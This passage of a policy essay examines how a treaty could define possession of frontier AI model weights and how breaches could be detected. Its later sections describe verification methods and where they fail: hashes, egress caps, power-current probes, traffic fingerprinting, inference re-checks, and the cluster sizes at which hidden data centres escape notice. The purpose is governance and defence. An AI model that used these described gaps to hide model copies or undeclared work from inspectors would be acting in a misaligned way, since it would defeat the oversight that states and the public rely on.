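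The same rule's main exception for allied companies treated the owner of the weights as their recipient, so a host did not become the recipient by renting out storage. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave storage facilities, including rented ones, until January 2026 to meet the rule's security standards, eight months longer than it allowed for the rest of the rule. A treaty that placed similar duties on hosts would also need to give them extra time, because securing a building takes longer than changing a contract.

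California's SB 53 puts responsibility for storage on the developer. According to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a "catastrophic risk" is a serious, foreseeable danger that a frontier developer will contribute substantially to a disaster through its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must do one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. By including storage, legislators recognized that keeping a model can be dangerous even when nobody is using it. But a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a cloud company that only stores one has no duties under this definition. A developer that rents the disks probably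 remains responsible, since the storage is still its own in the ordinary sense.

SB 53 also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying", or combination with other software. A developer that licenses its weights to a managed service has therefore deployed the model, but one that stores an encrypted backup with a cloud company has not, because the company can't use it. A treaty could adopt this distinction to decide when a host becomes more than a custodian. The statute's definition of a critical incident is less useful because it covers theft of the weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, whereas the parties to a treaty would want to know about a theft before anyone was hurt.

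For a host that only rents out machines, custodian duties are the best choice. The host would keep records of who rented large numbers of chips and where their files and backups were, protect the machines, and report thefts. On a valid order, it would freeze a model and later delete it. Freezing should come first because a mistaken deletion could destroy a company's most valuable property, and a short delay does little harm if the model is already off and nobody can copy it. American officials have taken a similar approach to data centres that may have received AI chips without the right licence. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that guidance from May 2026 does not, until further notice, require these data centres to stop using or storing the chips. The rule for a banned model would need to be stricter, at least about running it.

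A company that runs a managed service should count as a full possessor of the models it offers. AWS, for example, chose the models it sells on Bedrock, has their weights, and can run them without anyone's permission. Treating AWS as only a storage provider would give one of the largest holders of frontier models fewer duties than a small company that runs a single copy.

### Territory, nationality and control

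If a cloud host must delete a model on a government's order, it needs to know which government has the authority to give that order. The Chemical Weapons Convention identifies the responsible state by ownership, possession and location, which works when states hold the weapons. Private companies hold most models, so an AI agreement also has to specify which state is responsible for a company.

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Malaysia, a South Korean developer's model is on its machines, and all three states have joined the agreement. A territorial rule makes Malaysia responsible. A nationality rule makes the United States or South Korea responsible, depending on whether it applies to the host or the developer. Under a control rule, responsibility falls to the home state of whoever can decide to run that copy of the model.

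| Arrangement in the Malaysian data centre | Territory | Host's nationality | Developer's nationality | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer rents machines and alone has the key | Malaysia | United States | South Korea | South Korea |
| The American host sells the model as a managed service | Malaysia | United States | South Korea | United States |
| The Malaysian government runs its own copy there | Malaysia | United States | South Korea | Malaysia |

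Only the control column changes with the arrangement. It shows which party's decision matters most, but inspectors have to understand the contracts and the keys before they know which government to contact. Two states could each insist for months that the other's company was in control.

Enforcement is much simpler for the state where the machines stand. Malaysia, for example, can send police to a data centre on its territory, cut the power and seize the disks without anyone's cooperation. But its authority ends at the border, and there may be copies of the model elsewhere. When an Azure customer chooses a "Global" deployment, Microsoft may process its requests in any region where the model is available, although its stored data stay in the region it chose. If a government removed the model from one data centre, local customers might still be using it an hour later on machines in another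 country.

A state also cannot always act freely within its own territory. In 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement for a "data embassy", a server room in Luxembourg that holds backup copies of Estonian government data. As with an ordinary embassy, Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. If Estonia kept a banned model there, a purely territorial rule would require Luxembourg to delete a file in a room it had agreed not to enter. Foreign military bases raise the same problem. In such places, the guest state should bear the duty, and the host state should at least have to report that the sites exist.

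A nationality rule applies to a company wherever it operates. The United States already uses one for data. In 2013, American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, but Congress changed the law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. American providers must now produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is stored. A similar rule for weights would let the US government order a company to delete every copy in its worldwide network, which no state could do alone under a territorial rule.

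A company's nationality is less clear. In the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case, the International Court of Justice treated a company as Canadian because it was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada, although Belgians reportedly owned most of the shares. By that test, a Malaysian subsidiary that owned the data centre would be Malaysian. American export law instead uses the location of the headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent. An agreement should do the same, or any developer could change its nationality by setting up a subsidiary. It would still need a rule for joint ventures with no single parent company.

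American rules combine place and nationality. The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers data centres "wherever located", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, but whether it applies depends on where their customers have their headquarters or ultimate parent. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence to send chips to Malaysia and four other countries, where officials fear that someone will pass them on, but companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

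The American owner in the example could therefore receive chips in Malaysia without that licence, while a Malaysian company there would need one. The American owner would need a licence if it began supplying a Chinese customer with computing power above the threshold. Exempting its own companies makes sense for a country that trusts them, but Malaysia would probably not accept such an exemption in a treaty between equals. A treaty should use nationality to decide which state must supervise a company, not to excuse the company from the rules.

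### When the host state stays outside

A treaty does not bind a state that has not agreed to it, a principle that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codified in 1969. If Malaysia stayed outside the agreement in the example, it would have no duty to inspect the data centre or let others inspect it. No state would then be responsible under the territorial rule. The United States could still order the American host to shut down the machines, and South Korea could order the developer to delete the weights or withhold the key.

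Those orders would work only while the companies could carry them out. Malaysia could forbid the host's local staff to obey, as the European Union has forbidden its companies to comply with certain American sanctions since 1996. It could also seize the building. That would give it the encrypted files but not necessarily the keys, which is a good reason to keep the keys in a member state. If the machines were running when they were seized, the keys would already be inside them, and only confidential computing would still protect the files.

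Keeping the weights out of non-member states would be safer. Member states could forbid their companies to place restricted models there, or allow it only in approved facilities with confidential computing and keys held elsewhere. The companies would lose some business, and distant customers would get slower service. The restriction would also encourage governments that want to host models to join the agreement.

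Members cannot rely on nationality when the developer and the host are also from non-member states. They could then act only on what those companies need from abroad, above all chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule by restricting imports from them, requiring licences for more chip exports, or lowering their status in American export law. Treaty members could agree on similar measures in advance. These measures would work better against a country that still needed to buy chips than against one that already had a fully equipped data centre, since a few old servers can keep running a stolen model for years.

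### Dividing overlapping duties

If every connected state is fully responsible, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no copy of a model is left without a responsible state. But each government may wait for another to act, and the company may receive conflicting orders. On the same day, the Malaysian government could order a host in Malaysia to preserve a model as evidence and the US government could order the host to delete it.

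Space law has a partial solution. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, several states can count as launching the same satellite, for instance because one paid for the launch and another provided the site. They must jointly choose one of them to register it. States could likewise choose one state to register each hosted copy of a restricted model. That state would maintain the entry and answer inspectors' questions, and the others would keep their power to act. If they couldn't agree within a month, the state where the machines stand could register the copy by default.

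American officials also had to choose one responsible company for each application to become an approved data centre. In guidance on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that different parties may own the building, own the chips, guard the site, manage digital security and use the computing power. It wanted the chips' owner to apply. That was sensible for a rule about chips, but for weights the better choice is the party that can decide to run the model, because the chips' owner may not know which model is on them.

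The guidance also avoided double counting. Chips sent under an ordinary licence counted towards the host country's limit. If the company was approved as a trusted operator, its chips counted instead towards its own limit for that country. An agreement that capped the number of copies each state could hold would need a similar rule, or a single copy in Malaysia might count towards three states' limits.

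The agreement could set out who must act, and in what sequence, when a model has to be deleted. The party in control would have to delete it first and certify that it had done so. If it failed to act within, say, three days, the territorial state would order the host to freeze the machines and then remove the files. If that state did nothing for another week, the host's home state would have to give the order. In an emergency, any of them could have the model switched off at once, since that can be reversed. Deletion would still wait until the state that keeps the register confirmed that no other member needed the copy as evidence.

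An owner can also sell a data centre while a model is on its machines. The seller should have to tell the registering state before the sale, and remain responsible until the buyer has accepted the custodian's duties in writing. Otherwise a company could end its duties by selling the building, with the disks still in it, to a buyer in a non-member state.

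## One deployment tested against each definition

The following case is invented, but companies and governments already use arrangements like each of those in it. Six states, A to F, have joined an agreement that bans possession of frontier models.

A developer based in State A has trained a closed-weight model above the agreement's threshold, with a trillion weights at 8 bits each. The developer keeps the original on its own disks, beside chips that could run it, but does not run it itself. A cloud host, also based in A, has a readable copy in its data centre in State B and sells access to the model as a managed service. A storage company in State C keeps an encrypted backup for the developer, which keeps the key in A. A bank in State D uses the model through the host's API.

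A ministry in State E has the model on a sealed server in its own building. The disks hold encrypted weights, and the chips decrypt them only for software that the developer has approved. Only the ministry's staff can start the model, but it stops working unless the developer renews its licence each month.

A university in State F has a 4-bit copy of a different model, which its developer released openly and which is also above the threshold. The university has eight H100 chips and last ran the copy in the spring.

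At first, the agreement treats encrypted copies, compressed copies and published models like any others, and whether a holder knew about a copy makes no difference. A state has duties if a possessor is based there, or if its territory contains a copy through which someone possesses a model.

### Four clauses and whom they cover

| Definition | Clause |
|---|---|
| Custody | A party possesses a frontier model if it holds a copy of the model's weights. |
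| Access | A party possesses a frontier model if it can obtain the model's outputs on request. |
| Operation | A party possesses a frontier model if it selects the weights that a set of chips runs and can start and stop the program. |
| Control | A party possesses a frontier model if it can run the model without anyone else's consent. |

| Party or state | Custody | Access | Operation | Control |
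|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (A) | Reached | Reached | Disputed: selects the weights on the ministry's server but cannot start it | Reached |
| Cloud host (based in A, machines in B) | Reached | Reached | Reached | Disputed: needs the developer's permission but not its help |
| Storage company (C) | Reached | Disputed: could open an account | Not reached | Not reached |
| Bank (D) | Not reached | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |
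| Ministry (E) | Reached | Reached | Disputed: can start the model but not select the weights | Not reached |
| University (F) | Reached | Reached | Disputed: has not run its copy since spring | Reached |
| State A | Reached | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| State B | Reached | Reached | Reached | Disputed: depends on the host |
| State C | Reached | Disputed: depends on the storage company | Not reached | Disputed: the developer must get the backup back before running it |
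| State D | Not reached | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| State E | Reached | Reached | Disputed: depends on who runs the sealed server | Not reached |
| State F | Reached | Reached | Disputed: depends on the university | Reached |

The custody clause covers three of the four firms and five of the six states. Nothing is left in dispute, but only because the agreement has already settled the hard questions about encrypted and altered copies. The storage company cannot read its file, but it is as much in breach as the developer. The bank is not in breach, although its staff may use the model all day.

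The access clause also covers three firms and five states, but it includes the bank and State D instead of the storage company and State C. The words "can obtain" leave the status of the storage company and State C in doubt. The storage company has no account with the host but could probably open one in a few minutes. If that is enough, nearly every adult in the six states possesses the model. A drafter could avoid this by covering only parties that already have an account.

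The clause also puts the bank and the university in the same position, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists API access and downloadable weights as separate levels of access. If both models were banned, the host could cut off the bank the same day, but nobody could do that to the university.

The host is the only firm certain to be an operator, so the definition also covers States A and B. With the sealed server, the developer selects the weights and the ministry starts the program, so neither clearly does everything the operation clause requires. On a strict reading, a frontier model could run every day with no possessor. Adding "alone or jointly" to the clause would make both operators. Whether the university is an operator depends on how long a party remains one after it stops running the model. The clause could settle this by covering anyone who has run the model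 in the past year.

The developer, the university and their two states are the only parties the control clause certainly covers. It does not cover the ministry, which uses a newer and probably more capable model than the university's, because the developer can let the licence lapse. Whether it covers the host depends on whether "consent" means legal permission or practical help. The host needs a licence from the developer, but its machines would keep working if the developer withdrew that licence. The practical reading suits an agreement concerned with what parties could do, and it would add the host and State B. State C's position matters less, since the developer can already run its original in State A.

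### A real order with the same ambiguity

A similar wording problem arose on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the order could be read in at least three ways. If it controlled only the weights, it would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users, who never receive the weights. It might instead have controlled dangerous outputs, such as help with cyberattacks. The broadest reading is that it controlled any use of the running model.

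Suppose State A sent the same order to the developer and the host. If the order covered only weights, the bank in D could carry on as before, but a researcher from D who worked in the developer's office could no longer open the weight files. If it covered dangerous outputs, the bank could keep its account as long as the host's filters worked. The broadest reading would cut off both the bank and the researcher. None of the four clauses deals with the researcher separately, because she handles the weights on her employer's behalf. If she took a copy home, she would be treated like any other holder.

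Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a model is probably not an export. The American rule on showing technology to foreign nationals requires a "release" of the technology, and someone who sends a prompt never sees the weights or the code. In 2016, officials also explained that potential access to technology is not itself a release, which would exclude the storage company in the invented case.

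The government could answer that a customer can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, but the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because distillation can be worthwhile even when it recovers none of the original weights.

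Others also doubted that the order covered ordinary users. In Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, says the letter is so badly drafted that it might not restrict API or chatbot access at all. Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the difficulty arose because officials wrote the rules for the transfer of an identifiable item, then applied them to a service that anyone can use at any time.

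Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. A company had challenged the order in court a week earlier.

Anthropic had shut off its customers even though lawyers doubted that the order applied to them. Cautious firms would probably also comply in many of the cases the table marks as disputed, especially if the penalties included prison. For example, the storage company might refuse all encrypted files, and the university might delete a copy that it could lawfully have kept. A government that wanted to keep a model would be more likely to interpret a disputed case in its own favour.

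### Changing one fact at a time

In the next table, the lower figure in each range excludes disputed cases and the higher figure includes them. The ministry and the university are not firms, so they affect only the number of states.

| Version of the case | Custody | Access | Operation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 3 firms, 5 states | 3–4 firms, 5–6 states | 1–2 firms, 2–4 states | 1–2 firms, 2–4 states |
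| Encrypted copies exempt | 2 firms, 3–4 states | No change | No change | 1–2 firms, 2–3 states |
| Compressed copies exempt | 3 firms, 4 states | 3–4 firms, 4–6 states | 1–2 firms, 2–3 states | 1–2 firms, 1–3 states |
| Open weights exempt | 3 firms, 4 states | 3–4 firms, 4–6 states | 1–2 firms, 2–3 states | 1–2 firms, 1–3 states |
| State B leaves | 3 firms, 4 states | 3–4 firms, 4–5 states | 1–2 firms, 1–3 states | 1–2 firms, 2–3 states |
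| A thief in State D has a copy | 3 firms, 6 states | No change | No change | 1–2 firms, 3–5 states |

**Encrypted copies.** If encrypted copies were exempt, the storage company and State C would not possess the model under the custody clause. The ministry's status would be disputed, because its server holds both an encrypted file and the chips that can decrypt it. The developer could also encrypt its original, lock the key in a safe and claim that it no longer held the model. It would still possess the model under the control clause, because it could retrieve the key at any time.

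An exemption for compressed copies would cover the university's copy, which is probably the least worrying in the case. The university would then be in the same position as the storage company under the access clause, because it could open an account with the host. The exemption would have a larger effect if the host replaced its copy with a 4-bit version. Most customers would notice little difference, but the host and State B would no longer possess the model under any of the clauses.

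An exemption for **open weights** changes the same cells, but the host cannot use it on its own, because the closed model would qualify only if the developer published its weights.

That assumes the exemption covers only published models. Hoefer contrasts two ways for a government to decide which models to control. It can control only models that add to what an adversary could already do, or it can control any model with a dangerous capability. If the university's open model were as capable as the closed one, the first approach would exempt both models, and no entries would remain in the table. The second would keep controls on the closed model even if the open one were exempt. The first approach also requires officials to know what every other model can do, so Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the second, which is easier to administer. The second is also safer for an agreement meant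 to prevent a catastrophe.

**State B leaves the agreement.** The host remains a possessor because it is based in A, so the number of firms does not change. State B no longer has any duties, and inspectors lose their right to enter the data centre. If the host had been based in B too, it would no longer have counted as a possessor under any clause. The bank in D could then keep using the model, and only the access clause would cover it.

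B might accept inspections without rejoining. Scher and colleagues suggest this for Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles. Taiwan admits international nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could cover the data centre in B, but only with B's continued consent.

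**A thief copies the file.** Suppose a thief in State D owns two servers with eight H100s each and has taken a readable copy from the host's machines in B. The thief immediately possesses the model under the custody, access and control definitions, but meets the operation definition only once the copy is running. Under the custody clause, State D now has a duty to delete the file, although its government doesn't know the file exists. If the thief had instead taken the encrypted backup from C, they would still meet the custody definition but not the control definition.

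The theft does not change the host's own position, because the host still has its copy. The host has not transferred the model to anyone either, so a ban on transfers would not apply to it. A requirement that the host prevent thefts would have to be a separate duty in the agreement.

Such thefts are a realistic concern. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes disguising how weights are laid out in chip memory, points out that companies run models on rented and shared machines in many places, and that the weights stay the same over millions of requests. So a thief has many possible targets and plenty of time. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned in 2025 that sending a model abroad adds some risk of theft even when the recipient is trustworthy and the country is an ally.

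### Combining the definitions

An agreement can use different definitions for different rules. Suppose that the six states replace the total ban with a system of approvals. Under the custody rule, nobody may hold the weights of a frontier model without approval. Anyone who runs a model, alone or jointly, also needs an operating licence. Under the access rule, a company that lets others use a model must check who they are and refuse those the agreement bars, but the customers have no duties.

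| Combination | Gaps it closes | Gaps it leaves | Parties with more than one duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody and operation | Unapproved idle copies; unlicensed running | Barred customers can use an approved service | Developer, host, ministry, university |
| Custody and access | Unapproved idle copies; barred customers | Approved holders can run a model at any scale | Developer, host |
| Operation and access | Unlicensed running; barred customers | The backup in C; a stolen copy until someone runs it | Developer, host |
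| Custody and control | The backup and the sealed server, which control alone can miss | Barred customers; running at any scale | Developer, host, university |
| Custody, operation and access | All of the gaps above | Providers outside the agreement | Developer and host (three each); ministry and university (two each) |

Combining all three definitions leaves the fewest gaps. The bank has no paperwork, and the storage company needs approval only to hold the backup. The host has three sets of duties, which is reasonable for a company that holds the weights, runs the model and sells access to it. The developer also has three, because it holds the original, jointly operates the sealed server and supplies the model to the ministry.

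Combining custody with control doesn't add any parties to those covered by custody alone, since every party that has control in this case also holds the weights. Control is more useful for deciding who must act first, for example when several parties could delete the same copy.

The duplication is hardest to justify for the university, which would need one approval to keep its copy and another to run it for a few weeks a year. An operating licence could include permission to hold the copies it requires, so each party would apply only once. The agreement could also exempt operation below a set scale. The ministry and the developer could share a licence for the sealed server, with the developer responsible for the software and the ministry for how its staff use it.

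American officials once tried a narrower combination in the AI Diffusion Rule. Its conditions for approved data centres, reproduced on the trade-law website CustomsMobile, restricted the storage and transfer of controlled weights and limited fine-tuning of a controlled model to a quarter of the operations used to train it originally. But the data centres could still sell API access and rent out chips for inference, and officials would have restricted those services only if computing resources in the United States faced equivalent limits. In the invented case, the host would have had to secure its copy in B, but nothing would have changed for the bank. Treaty drafters could include the same promise of equal treatment, because State B would be more willing to accept limits that also applied to data centres in A.

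The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the British Parliament by ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, combines the definitions differently. It would make developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence a crime, but not merely holding one. After a conviction, the court would have to order the forfeiture of the weights and "any copy, derivative, or backup" relevant to the offence, and would then normally order their destruction. Large suppliers of computing power would keep a register of their customers, and any supplier would have to report a suspected offence.

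If the closed model were a superintelligence and all six states had this law, the host would be guilty of operating it. The storage company would have committed no offence by keeping the backup, but a court that convicted the host or the developer could probably still order the backup destroyed. This spares innocent custodians, but it also means the courts could not order the thief's copy destroyed until they had convicted someone of a related offence, and by then the thief could have made more copies.

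The Sanders and Casar bill covers developing, possessing, funding and deploying in a single ban. According to Reason, the ban applies to both internal and external deployment. If the closed model had a precursor trait, the developer would breach the ban by building it and again by keeping it. The ministry would possess the model and arguably deploy it internally. A prosecutor might even argue that the bank's fees funded it.

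Overlapping bans make it harder for a violator to escape liability because one banned act is defined too narrowly, but they could also lead to several penalties for a single act. An agreement that combines definitions should therefore require states to punish holding and running the same copy as one breach. Giving a copy to someone else should remain a separate breach, because it creates another holder.

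## How a breach of each definition could be detected

A state can't punish anyone for holding or running a banned model until someone finds out about it. The definitions differ in how easily inspectors could discover a breach and how well they could then prove it.

### Copies on disks

No search can show that a whole country has no hidden copy of a file that fits on one consumer drive. If inspectors searched every known data centre and found no banned model, they would have shown only that those machines held no readable copy that day. Open-weight models are even harder to police. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations as of mid-2025, and consider it infeasible to stop people from using them because many are open-weight.

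Inspectors can check much more about a copy that its holder has declared. They would start by recording a cryptographic hash of the weight files. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single weight gives a different one. Nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can register a model's hash without revealing any weights. If police later find a file on someone else's server, they can compute its hash in under an hour, and a match shows that the file is an exact copy.

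A hash of the registered weights does not prove that the developer registered the model it uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests testing a model inside protected hardware that can confirm its weights are the ones the developer trained or deployed. Hashes also cannot identify altered copies, because any change to the weights changes the hash.

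Access logs record which accounts opened or copied the weight files. They help catch a thief or a careless employee, but a dishonest owner's administrators can usually edit them. If the owner had to send inspectors a hash of the log every day, they could detect later edits, but not copies that the software never logged.

A limit on outgoing data doesn't depend on the owner's records. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have sent out more than 10 gigabytes of weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of measures meant to withstand the most capable attackers, calls for a cap built into the hardware, so it works even if nobody notices the theft. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, sending out a one-terabyte model would take 100 days.

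But the cap has to leave room for the model's answers. A token takes about two bytes to send as a plain number, so the 168 billion tokens that DeepSeek's service generated in a day would come to about 340 gigabytes. Under a cap that high, a one-terabyte file could leave in three days. A cluster of 16 chips that generated half a billion tokens a day would need a daily cap of only about one gigabyte, and the same file would then take almost three years to leave. The standard assumes that models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and requires other controls where they aren't much larger. Text compresses better than weights do, so a provider that compressed its answers could accept a lower cap. No cap covers copies that left before inspectors installed it, or a drive that someone carries out of the building.

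Inspectors could also witness a deletion. MIRI's draft lets parties destroy AI chips only under oversight, with an approved method and a certificate. A treaty could require the same for deleting weights. Inspectors would hash the file to confirm which model it is, watch staff wipe or shred the drives, and sign the certificate. Unlike destroying a chip, this would prove only that those drives no longer hold the model.

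Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep each model's weights in a few monitored sites, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from removing them. They estimate this would take one to five years to develop. Inspectors would have to be present from the start of training, since the developer could otherwise copy the weights before they arrived. The approach would not work for models that anyone can already download.

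### Power and traffic at declared clusters

Under the operation definition, inspectors can monitor machines rather than files. Article VII of MIRI's draft requires continuous verification at every declared cluster above the 16-chip limit. The methods it lists are resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, features built into the chips, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and re-running declared work. If these methods do not give enough assurance, the operator must switch off the chips, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

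The article is designed mainly to catch large training runs. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, and that they do not know how hard it would be to monitor inference. Many companies already look for customers who want help with biological weapons, for example, but it is unclear how much they miss. In a talk to researchers, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) raised the same concern about models that can do AI research. Inspectors can keep track of a few thousand human experts, but finding out whether anyone is running such a model "looks like a much harder problem".

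Power measurements illustrate the difference. During training, a chip repeatedly updates the weights, and each update leaves a distinctive mark in the current the chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. When they disguised training in four ways, the software detected it in at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises and in 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An extra rule raised the fourth figure to at least 98 per cent.

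Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained software only on recordings of declared work, so that it would flag anything else. On one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate a cluster of 16 chips, each with a probe, would produce about 44 false alarms a day that somebody would have to investigate. The method also needs trustworthy recordings. When a permitted task was missing from them, the software raised almost constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. When the recordings included training, it could miss later training without any sign that something was wrong.

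Both experiments were designed to catch training. To enforce a ban on running a particular model, inspectors would need to distinguish its inference from a permitted model's, and Kimpson used only one small model design, with 168 million weights. A meter for a whole building would be cheaper than a probe on every chip and could reveal a secret training run, but it also could not show which model was answering requests. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), training adds a regular pulse to the power a facility draws, while inference does not.

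Network traffic is more useful, because inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that computes hashes of the data entering and leaving a data centre. Optical splitters send the operator the same signal that the inspectors receive, so it can check that they get nothing but hashes. The operator stores the data itself. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show what work it came from. The number of checks does not have to grow with the traffic:

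chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of checks)

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device could not detect a banned model whose answers never left the building.

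### Checking that an answer came from the declared model

An inspector can give a request to the declared model on a trusted machine and compare the result with the answer the operator sent, but a mismatch doesn't prove a breach. Honest answers often differ too, because the software picks tokens partly at random and chips round numbers differently depending on how they group the arithmetic. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers ran the same prompt 1,000 times with the random choice turned off and still got 80 different answers.

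Their method makes the random choices repeatable. The operator and the inspector use the same seed, a number from which software generates all the random noise. For each possible token, the software adds some of this noise to the model's score, then picks the token with the highest total. The inspector repeats the calculation and works out:

gap = highest total − total of the token the operator sent

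Suppose the model gives "river" a score of 5.0 and "stream" 4.6, and the noise added to them is 0.30 and 0.75. The totals are 5.30 and 5.35, so the software should pick "stream". The gap is the difference between the highest total and the total of the token the operator sent, so it is zero for "stream" and 0.05 for "river". Rounding could explain a gap of 0.05, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens, because a slightly altered model still picks the same token most of the time.

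Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98 per cent of an honest operator's tokens matched the inspector's exactly. With false alarms held to 1 per cent, the method could almost perfectly identify an operator that had substituted a 4-bit copy from 300 tokens, or about half a page of text. Detecting smaller changes, such as storing only the key-value cache in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In the largest model, the method reliably detected the smallest changes only when the operator and the inspector used the same type of chip.

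The operator does no extra computing. The inspector has to run the model, but can process a finished answer all at once, three to five times as fast as the model generates one. Checking one answer in a thousand would therefore take about one chip for every 3,000 to 5,000 that the operator uses, but the inspector would always need enough chips to hold the model.

Other methods are more precise but less convenient. If the operator also saves compressed records of the model's intermediate results, an inspector can detect a 4-bit copy from two tokens. *TOPLOC* (2025) introduced an earlier version of this idea, and Karvonen and colleagues cut the data it needs by 25 to 75 per cent. However, the records show only that the model processed a text, not that it generated the text. *EigenAI* (2026) removes the rounding differences so that an honest re-run matches exactly, but the inspector then needs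 the same kind of chip and software. A cryptographic proof would avoid the re-run, but with one method, proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 41 days.

All of these methods check declared answers. If an operator runs a banned model and does not declare the work, inspectors have nothing to re-run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, proposes adding up the chip time that the declared work should have taken and comparing it with the chip time estimated from power meters. A much higher estimate would mean that the chips had also done undeclared work. The method is meant for projects that use thousands of chips. If a banned model ran on sixteen chips in a cluster of 10,000, it would occupy 0.16 per cent of them, which is probably less than the error in the estimate.

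An operator could also use machines that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how large a hidden data centre must be before others can find it. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below. Even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if the operator deliberately concealed them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips, out of about 20 million, have no known owner.

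### Altered copies

To detect a quantized, pruned or fine-tuned copy, inspectors need a test of whether it was derived from the original model, rather than a hash. Most of these tests compare weights. Training starts from random numbers, so separately trained models have unrelated weights even if they behave alike. Altering a model changes its weights but usually preserves much of their original pattern.

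*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A score near 1 indicates descent and a score near 0 indicates none.

| Model compared with the original | Number tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized | 6 | 0.999 |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned briefly | 3 | 0.980 |
| 30 to 70 per cent pruned | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled from the original | 3 | 0.002 |
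| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |

Even the lowest-scoring pruned copy scored 0.855. The distilled models scored about the same as unrelated models, which suits a rule that covers only files containing a substantial part of the original weights. But 24 unrelated and distilled models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the test wrongly matched none of them, the true rate could be as high as about 12 per cent.

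The tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) provide a firmer basis because they produce a p-value, the probability of finding at least that much similarity between two independently trained models. If inspectors required a p-value below one in a million, they would wrongly match independent models about once in a million comparisons. The most general test does not exactly guarantee this error rate. The tests also do not show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor.

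*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarity scores of at least 0.91 for six pairs of models related through pruning, quantization or distillation. One pair included an Alibaba model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. It scored 0.98 against a second Alibaba model, although DeepSeek had started from a third. If an agreement banned only one of these three models, a high score would not be enough to convict someone of possessing it.

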